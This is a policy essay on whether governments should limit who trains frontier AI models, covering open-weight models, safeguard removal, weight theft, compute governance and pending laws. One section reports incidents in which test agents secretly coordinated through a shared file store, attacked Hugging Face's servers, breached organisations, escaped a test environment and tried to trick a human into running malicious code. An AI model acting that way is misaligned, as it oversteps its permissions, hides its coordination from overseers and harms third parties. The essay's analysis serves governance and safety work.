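A model's weights have to fit in a computer's memory, so the hardware it needs depends mostly on how many weights it has and how much space each one takes. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. When compressed to half a byte per weight, the model loses some quality but takes up only 4 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

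OpenAI has published two larger models, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, they take up about 10 and 60 gigabytes, so the smaller one fits on a good gaming computer and the larger one on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. In the NBC News tests, these two models gave dangerous answers 97% of the time. An individual can therefore already run a fairly capable model at home that will answer almost anything, though it is well below the frontier.

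The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is more than twelve H100s can hold. Cloud companies usually rent these chips in machines of eight, so a user would need two machines. At $2 per chip per hour, the sixteen chips cost $32 an hour. The individual with $5,000 could run the model for about 156 hours, and a small group with $300,000 could run it continuously for more than a year.

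Tse and colleagues argued that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models demand so much compute and expertise. That is reasonable if the attacker has to buy the hardware. But someone who wants advice doesn't need to run a model day and night, and 156 hours is enough time to ask many questions. Setting up sixteen chips across two machines still takes some engineering skill, which would stop many people, although a chatbot could help with much of it and would have no reason to refuse.

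The user may not need to rent chips either, because companies host the leading open models and charge customers for the amount of text processed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models were much cheaper to run than closed ones in the UK tests. A hosting company can filter and monitor its traffic as a developer can, but some offer not to keep any customer data. That option is meant for uses such as protecting a private benchmark, but it would also be useful to criminals.

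Cheap access to a capable model helps most with attacks that happen entirely on computers, where the model can do the work itself. A user who wanted a biological weapon would still face the practical difficulties that most of the novices in the Boston trial failed to overcome. But with an open model, that user would not have to risk describing the plan to a company that might call the police.

Nobody can recall a model after its developer releases it for download, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*. Deleting the download page doesn't remove the copies that people have already saved.

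### Attempts to make open models safer

Developers of open models train them to refuse harmful requests. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI tested whether these safeguards withstand tampering by users in 21 of the most popular open-weight models, and got past them in all 21. Casper estimates that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs at most a few thousand dollars, which the lone individual in this report's comparisons could afford.

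Filtering the training data is more promising, and Casper recommends it for hosted models too. The developer removes dangerous material, such as much of the research on biohazards, before training. If a model has only been trained to refuse, a user who removes the refusal gets the knowledge behind it, whereas a filtered model shouldn't have that knowledge at all. Someone who wanted to restore it would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, and a person with no training in biology might struggle to recognise the right papers.

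Filtering works less well if the user can supply the information. A model that is good at general scientific reasoning may be able to explain a paper it has never seen, and models increasingly come with search tools that can fetch one. Filtering also makes the model less useful because, as Casper points out, a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone make a harmful pathogen.

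Filtering is also much better suited to biology than to computer attacks. A developer can leave research on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still offer an assistant that most customers will like. But finding a weakness in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing one, and programming is among the main uses of these models. It's hard to see what a developer could filter out to make a model useless to hackers without also ruining it for programmers.

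Even a perfect filter would protect the public only if every developer of a capable open model used it, because an attacker can download whichever model is unfiltered. FAR.AI describes the same problem for hosted models, but a developer can later fix a hosted model with weak safeguards, while an open one will stay in circulation.

Tech Against Terrorism wants measures "at the distribution and evaluation layers", not a ban on open models. This could mean that developers test a model more thoroughly before release and that platforms stop hosting altered copies. Making those copies harder to find would probably deter some impulsive people with little technical skill, but it would do less against a patient attacker, who needs to find only one copy.

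Keeping models closed would also sacrifice substantial benefits. Özcan and colleagues credit open models with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools, so they reject a simple choice between open and closed. In practice, a developer has to decide whether to publish a model before it knows what others will do with it. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't reverse publication.

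### Theft and distillation

Someone might also use a stolen copy of a hosted model. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks copies were circulating publicly. But those researchers had permission to hold the files, so the leak is weak evidence about how hard it would be to steal weights from a company that guards them closely.

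A thief from outside would have to get into the company's network, find the weights, and copy up to a terabyte of data without anyone noticing. An employee could skip some of these steps but would risk prison. States are the most likely to succeed because they can pay specialists for years and recruit or plant insiders. However, AI agents that are good at breaking into networks could make theft feasible for others.

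A state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the model to the state's enemies. Theft therefore helps a low-resourced actor only if the thief sells the copy, loses it to another thief or wants to cause chaos. Any of these could happen. Like officially released weights, stolen weights could not be recalled once they were public, but the developer would have had no chance to filter the model or prepare anyone for its release.

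The developer of a weaker model can distill a stronger one without breaking in, by collecting a large number of its answers through ordinary accounts and training on them. A lone attacker usually has little reason to do this. If a hosted model answers the attacker's dangerous questions, the attacker can use it directly, and if it refuses, there are no answers to train on.

A company has more to gain from training on a hosted model's outputs because it wants general ability in subjects such as programming or mathematics. It can collect those outputs through harmless requests, which safeguards are not meant to block, and it has the compute to train a large model on them. If it then publishes the weights, individuals can download a model whose abilities came partly from the hosted one, without the hosted model's classifiers or monitoring.

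Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of an open model's ability comes from distillation. The Decoder's headline on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model trails so far behind on cyber exploits. That would make sense if a model can learn common tasks by imitation but needs its own practice on the hardest ones. But the model could also trail because Moonshot AI had less compute or hadn't tried to make it good at hacking.

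If distillation accounts for much of the progress in open models, hosted providers could have some influence over the lag by finding and closing accounts that send enormous numbers of varied requests. As with individual attackers, this would depend on stopping those customers from returning under another name.

### Predictions about the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a serious attack. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out the likely causes. The paper sketches two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Juelich is a co-author.

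They class a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, which injured thousands of people, would easily have qualified. The thresholds are very low compared with the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation, so the first major event could happen without providing much evidence that AI lets individuals threaten civilisation.

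Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, and the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, partly because researchers publish less about them and partly because there hasn't yet been a major one.

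His expectation about the model is plausible, since attackers can choose between models and most will presumably give up on one that keeps refusing. But it could be difficult to test. After an attack that involved a hosted model, almost everyone would call its safeguards poor, even if they had thought otherwise before. The prediction could be shown wrong only if someone had rated the model's safeguards before the attack, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does, and they were among the best.

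The recorded cases only partly support Casper's view. Attackers have mostly used well-known hosted chatbots, including some from companies that spend heavily on safeguards, but they have mostly asked for help with ordinary weapons. An attack on the scale Casper has in mind would need the kind of help those companies try hardest to block. If he is right, the attacker would use someone else's model, so better safeguards at the most careful companies would do little to prevent the attack.

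## Why the argument turns to those who build models

A limit on training frontier models would restrict companies and states. A person with a grievance and $5,000 could not train such a model anyway, so the limit would affect that person only indirectly, by reducing the number of dangerous models that developers might publish, thieves might steal or users might misuse. People who favour a limit accept this indirect approach because of premise 5, which says that training needs scarce resources that outsiders can observe. But even if premise 5 is true, governments could control what developers publish, or how people use the models, without restricting training.

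### Training is easier to restrain than running

Barnett argues for acting early because a frontier model may be trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs but can run on only a few. A government can prevent a dangerous model from being built by watching the few clusters large enough to train it, but to contain a model that already exists, it has to watch every cluster large enough to run it. The largest open models fit on sixteen H100s, so the clusters that run a model could be about 600 to 6,000 times smaller than those that train it.

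The small clusters would be much harder to find because they use far less electricity. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. By the same figures, sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, or as much as seven electric kettles. Nobody can connect the larger cluster to the grid without the power company knowing, but the smaller one could sit in an ordinary office.

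The model itself is also easy to move, since a one-gigabit internet connection can download a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours.

Deleting a dangerous model might not solve the problem either, because, as Barnett points out, a developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Even tamper-proof records of the training might not reveal a theft, because an attacker with access to the hardware could try to work out the weights from physical signs such as a chip's power use (a *side-channel attack*). The developer would find this easier than any outsider. Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor a developer that has trained such a model, though he warns that someone may have copied it before the monitoring began.

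Proof that no copies of a model remain matters a great deal for a treaty between rival states, since each would suspect the other of keeping one. It matters less for preventing misuse by individuals, because a copy that a government has hidden doesn't help a lone attacker unless it leaks. To protect the public from such attackers, a developer has to keep its copies secure but doesn't have to prove that none exist.

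### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A data centre for training frontier models can cover several football fields, and only about 140 data centres of the size that trained GPT-4 existed in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that infrared cameras can pick up the heat from undeclared data centres. But an observer can't tell from the building what the chips are doing, since a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when the operator tries to disguise the training.

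Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a hacker who hijacks chips loses access to them when the owner notices. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Chips can still reach people who aren't supposed to have them, though. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

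Compute is *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are. This lets a government write a rule about a training run of, say, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Sastry and colleagues said would cost at least $100 million at 2024 cloud prices. There is no comparable unit for the talent of a company's researchers. But governments have relied on companies to report their own figures, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check them.

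Finally, the chips come from a *concentrated supply chain*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually.

So premise 5 is true of frontier training today, but "scarce" is better supported than "observable". Governments can find the chips, but they still have to rely on a developer's own account of much of what it does with them. Chips that measured their own use would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

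Even perfect monitoring of this kind would not cover someone running a downloaded model on a few chips, because Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and consumer computing from the controls. Data-centre AI chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so governments can regulate them without affecting most people's computers. This makes the policy much less intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom considered.

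Sastry and colleagues accept this gap, and they expect governments to regulate the use of models as well as their development. They argue that rules on use aren't enough, because regulators can't find every copy of a model and the damage can spread far from where the model runs. For example, a user who gets a model to design a dangerous virus can send the design to thousands of people who have never used the model.

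### Three models that call for different rules

If a model could help an untrained person kill thousands of people, the best way to control it would depend on what it takes to train it and who holds its weights.

| The model | Limit on training | Ban on publishing weights | Safeguards and monitoring of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a giant cluster, and the developer keeps it closed | Works, but society loses the model's benefits | Adds nothing unless the developer might publish later | Work as well as the safeguards do, unless someone steals the weights |
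| Needs a giant cluster, and the developer publishes it | Works only before training | Works only before publication | Fail for private copies |
| Anyone can train it at home | Fails without policing ordinary computers | Stops only people who obey it | Fail |

#### A closed model

An individual who wants to use the closed model has to get past its safeguards or obtain a stolen copy. A government could require strong safeguards and good security, and the same facts that make a limit on training enforceable would make these rules enforceable, including that the developer would be easy to find. Premise 5 is a reason to regulate the large developers, but it doesn't establish whether governments should stop the training or require developers to protect the model. If the safeguards and security work, society is protected and still gets the benefits of the model.

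Withholding a dangerous model might not keep it out of the wrong hands. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or spies could steal a model its developer never meant to release, and that criminals and hostile states have little fear of legal penalties. Small risks at each company also add up. If five developers each had a 5% chance per year of losing a dangerous model's weights, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be 54%. At 1% per year, it would be 14%. States would probably keep their stolen copies secret, so the chance of individuals getting a model would be lower than these figures. Someone who thinks companies can't make the risk of theft low enough has a reason to oppose training such models, even if they trust the safeguards completely.

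#### A published model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A limit on training would prevent this, but so would a rule against publishing the weights, which would still let people use the model through the developer's servers. The rule against publishing is therefore the less restrictive option, unless the closed model is also too dangerous.

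Some Chinese developers have begun to hold back in this way while continuing to train models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. DeepSeek has since said that it may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

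These measures are better than nothing, but DeepSeek would be judging its own models, and the record of published testing is poor. Actualno cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% (about 31) came with published safety test results. The measures also don't address older models. Ding and Anderson report that hackers have used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and those hackers can keep using their copies whatever the company does next.

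One important advantage of limiting training rather than publishing is that a government may be able to enforce the limit abroad. The United States can't easily stop a company in another country from putting a model online, but together with its allies it can deny that company the chips to train one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These controls help most against countries that depend on imported chips and least against China, where many of the best open models come from.

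A limit on training also guards against companies changing their minds about publication. A company that keeps its model closed this year might publish it next year because it has new owners or a more profitable product. A legal ban on publication would prevent that while it stayed in force, but a model that was never trained needs no such ban.

#### A model trained at home

If a home computer were enough to train a dangerous model, rules for large developers would not cover everyone who could build it. A government would have to inspect ordinary computers, which would be as hopeless as confiscating glass and batteries in Bostrom's story. Barnett agrees that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues expect many risky capabilities to become possible on "ungovernable" compute over time, and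 want society to use the large, controlled clusters to develop defences first.

Some specialised models may already be this cheap to train. Training AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and $5,000 of rented compute would pay for 36 training runs of that size. AlphaFold is not a weapon, and a novice would struggle to assemble the data or know how to use the result. But if a harmful biological model needed no more compute than AlphaFold, a compute threshold set for frontier models would not cover it.

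The three models could also represent the same capability at different dates. A closed model might have an open equivalent four to eight months later, and a small group might be able to train its own after two to twelve years. A rule against publishing could lengthen the first gap, but it would have less effect on the second because algorithms would keep improving and chips would keep getting cheaper. Limiting frontier training might delay both the open equivalent and the small group's model, since people with little compute learn from stronger models and from the methods of large developers.

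### The comparison with nuclear material

Sastry and colleagues compare controlling compute with controlling uranium. A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to mine and enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and both require large facilities that are hard to hide. Other countries track the material through inspections, export controls and accounting. Nobody has committed nuclear terrorism in the almost 80 years since the first bombs, and these controls are probably part of the reason. The precedent is encouraging because controls aimed at states and industrial plants also seem to have kept nuclear weapons from small groups.

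Chips may even be easier to control at the source than nuclear goods. Each item restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. At a border, however, inspectors have instruments that detect radioactive material but not chips.

The comparison between chips and uranium no longer holds once training is finished. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because it does the work and is then free for another job. The valuable product is the set of weights, which people can copy, unlike uranium. Someone who downloads a dangerous model already has the part that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas someone who downloads a design for a nuclear bomb still needs kilograms of material that almost nobody can get. Sastry and colleagues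 say that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to this.

Nuclear controls can still do some good after knowledge of how to build a bomb has spread, because fissile material remains scarce. Controls on training have to work before the model exists, or at least before it leaks. The compute needed for a given capability also falls every year, while a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

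Nuclear technology and AI also differ in how easily governments can separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to let them use nuclear power without spreading the means to make weapons. The uses of a general-purpose model can't be separated this way, because the skills that help a scientist develop a drug could help a terrorist make a poison. A limit on training would therefore remove more of the useful work along with the danger than nuclear controls do. It would also apply mainly to private companies, which built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

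AI Frontiers adds that even a primitive nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually with performance. This is a good objection to treating every advanced model like a bomb, and it applies well to competition between states. It applies less well to a lone attacker, because an old model may be enough for a particular attack.

Both critiques favour other approaches. AI Frontiers proposes standards for particular uses, like those for medicines and aviation. Klyman and Piliero mainly want countries to agree on responsible behaviour, citing the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such agreements might restrain governments, but a person who wants to cause mass death has no reason to follow them. Klyman and Piliero concede that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, and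 that preventing their misuse or spread afterwards will be "next to impossible". This is very close to Barnett's reason for acting before training, although they draw a different conclusion.

### Models that act dangerously without a malicious user

The argument so far assumes that someone wants to cause harm and needs a model's help. A separate reason to control developers is that the model itself might act dangerously. That danger wouldn't depend on how many people share Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions or whether they could get the weights.

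Several incidents in 2026 have made this more than a theoretical worry. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks and looked for a way around the system that graded them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zostawili agentom AI swobodę działania*, which draws on analyses by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared file store, and one set up a kind of forum there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the library of AI models.

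IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own side. The intrusion exposed some private data but, according to OpenAI, no customer data.

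Weeks later, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The UK AI Security Institute found that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in its tests too. In one case, an agent tried to trick a human into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Ding and Anderson write that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the institute's test environments, but didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

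None of these incidents involved a terrorist, a jailbreak or a leaked copy. But OpenAI and Anthropic had given their models hacking tasks, so the incidents don't show that an ordinary chatbot is likely to attack someone unprompted. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, treats the incidents largely as failures of infrastructure. In some of them, the testers told the models that they were in a simulation but accidentally left a route to the internet open. Better isolation would have prevented those breaches. Other cases are less reassuring, because the models found and exploited weaknesses in the isolation itself, at companies with a great deal of expertise.

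The damage was small compared with the harm in premise 1, but Amodei expects worse. IBTimes UK quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is untested. Barnett doubts that even extreme responses would certainly stop such a model if it could also copy itself from server to server. He cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics.

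A closed model's security against thieves and safeguards against malicious users offer little protection if the model causes harm during the developer's own tests. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the danger might be greater inside the company, where a model could more easily reach private code and its own weights. The incidents support rules about how developers isolate and monitor their models, which would make sense even if nobody wanted to cause mass death. They support preventing developers from training more capable models only if developers can't reliably contain them.

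Barnett's position depends heavily on this second kind of danger, in which he includes models that could speed up research towards a more dangerous successor. Without it, his argument for stopping training would have to rely on misuse, and most of the misuse by individuals that stopping training could prevent would come from published or stolen weights.

The threat from malicious people is enough to justify rules against publishing dangerous weights and rules requiring good security and safeguards. A ban on training a model that the developer will keep closed is much harder to justify by that threat alone, because its supporters must show that thieves will obtain the weights or that users will get past the safeguards often enough to outweigh the model's benefits. Supporters who think the model might start an attack of its own don't have to show either.

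## Proposals and laws that limit who may build

Governments have done much less than Barnett asks. The European Union and several US states have passed AI laws that place duties on developers of very large models, but these laws don't forbid anyone to train one. The main existing rules meant to stop particular people from building such models are export controls, which deny advanced chips to some foreign buyers. People who want stricter limits have proposed government licences, a worldwide ceiling on training and a cap on how many AI chips a person may own.

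Most of these measures apply once training compute reaches a set threshold. The table converts the most common thresholds into hardware and rental cost, again assuming that an H100 runs at 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 9.5 months | $14,000 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 79 years | $1.4 million |
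| 10<sup>25</sup> | 790 years | $14 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 7,900 years | $140 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79,000 years | $1.4 billion |

An individual with $5,000 can't reach even the lowest amount. A small group with $300,000 could pay for about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> or more would not affect it.

### Duties on large developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold. Developers that publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the Act's other duties unless the model is classified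 this way.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. This power is effective over a hosted model but would do little about published weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 are similar. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a pending federal bill calls all three laws "closely related" and lists their subjects as transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

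A California developer that does all this can train any model it likes and publish the weights, unless its own plan rules that out. The law makes the company's promises in that plan binding, but a company that wants to publish a powerful model can write a plan that allows it.

These laws are based on the assumption that small builders are harmless because they can't afford a frontier model, which is true for now. Their effect on someone who wants to misuse a model is indirect. If the laws work, hosted models will have better safeguards, weights will be harder to steal, and regulators will learn about dangerous incidents sooner.

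### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would place more duties on larger developers.

| Class of developer | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
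| Frontier | Anyone above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a risk plan; pass a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Give a government-licensed verification organisation continuous access |

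The upper classes require revenue as well as spending, so a research company that spent billions before selling anything would stay in the lowest class and could train a very dangerous model without an audit. Such companies are rare, but the gap matters if the purpose is to catch danger early.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

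This is much narrower than a limit on training, because the Secretary would need evidence about a particular model. There are no test results before training begins, so an order would probably come only after the developer had a partly or fully trained model. The order could stop the developer from publishing weights, but only while the government kept renewing it. The same section would bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

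The sponsors deliberately leave small builders out. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, not on startups. Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a dangerous model became possible with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Congress would apparently have to change the law to cover it.

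The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

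The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's revision would instead let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She published a summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

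Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues describe them as eager to act on AI, though the form that action would take is unclear.

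Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. For models with published weights, testing before release is far more useful than an investigation afterwards. But the requirement would apply only after a model had been trained, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks a trained model is already too dangerous to keep.

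### Regulating companies instead of models

All these laws and bills use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to base coverage on the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They count only five to ten US firms at the frontier.

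They compare AI developers to banks. One failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it. An AI company can likewise create danger through conduct that has little to do with any one model. It might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might also own two models that are fairly safe apart but dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

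A rule for companies also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, whatever it called the models that had them.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies are involved. They leave open what the law should require, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face.

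Their approach is a sensible way to supervise the leading companies, but it is poorly suited to the problem of low-resourced attackers. According to figures Denain and Wu collected, Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development, far below the $1 billion threshold. Yet its GLM-5.2 was one of the two open models that trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in the UK government's tests of computer attacks. A rule with this threshold could miss the developers whose models an attacker is most likely to download, even if it applied to developers in China.

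Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people make biological weapons, a law about large companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk, though they strongly favour defending critical infrastructure.

### Licences

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it acts, whereas breaches of the duties described so far are mostly penalised afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing as a response to three problems with frontier models.

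- **Unexpected capabilities.** A skill can appear suddenly as training grows, and users also find new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that models solve harder problems when told to reason step by step.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers can't reliably prevent misuse, partly because the same output can be harmless or harmful. A paragraph of persuasive text may be an advertisement or propaganda, and the model often can't tell which.
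- **Proliferation.** Others soon copy what the leaders have done. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and publish an equivalent, and Google DeepMind's Gopher surpassed GPT-3 only seven months after OpenAI announced it.

These problems make each other worse. A developer that misses a dangerous ability in testing may publish the model's weights, and it is then too late to keep the model closed when someone discovers the ability.

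Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of licence. A *deployment licence* would work like the approval of a medicine, with the developer showing that a model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. A *development licence* would apply earlier and could require good security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

They give two reasons for the earlier licence. Thieves can steal a model before release, and companies use powerful models internally without ever releasing them. The United States has precedents in other fields. Experimental aircraft need special certification before test flights, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, accept inspections and let the government check their staff.

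In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring licences for the models of the time might be excessive. They reserved licensing for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, where other rules seem inadequate. That condition is closer to being met now, since Anthropic believes Claude Opus 5.5 has reached its lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. But before refusing a licence, a regulator would want evidence of how much novices gain from current models, and that evidence is missing.

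A licence for frontier models would not apply to most small builders, and Anderljung and colleagues want subsidies to help smaller companies that do need one. Exempting most small builders is reasonable as long as only leading models are dangerous. That condition might not last, because the paper's examples of rapid copying show that developers behind the frontier can build models that match earlier frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that once regulators know which abilities are dangerous, licensing could also cover training runs likely to reproduce them. This would gradually extend licensing from a few companies to many.

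### Export controls and published weights

Export controls restrict people based on where they are and whom they work for, so a large company in one country can be free to build what a similar company elsewhere cannot. They matter here because they can slow foreign developers who publish their weights and can keep chips or models from hostile groups.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes such controls central to a plan to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. The plan uses three methods taken from the control of weapons of mass destruction.

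- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, for example by having chips report their location.
- *Information security* means protecting the weights of leading models from theft.
- *AI security* means safeguards that detect and block malicious users, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the leading states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers their security. They don't ask these states to stop building. To stop terrorists, they rely on denying them what they need to build. This fits premise 3 because it assumes that advanced chips are what a small builder lacks.

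Tracking chips, however, does little to stop someone who rents them. A small group can rent eight H100s from an ordinary cloud company, and the chips never leave the data centre. To stop such a group, the company would have to know who its customers are and what they are doing.

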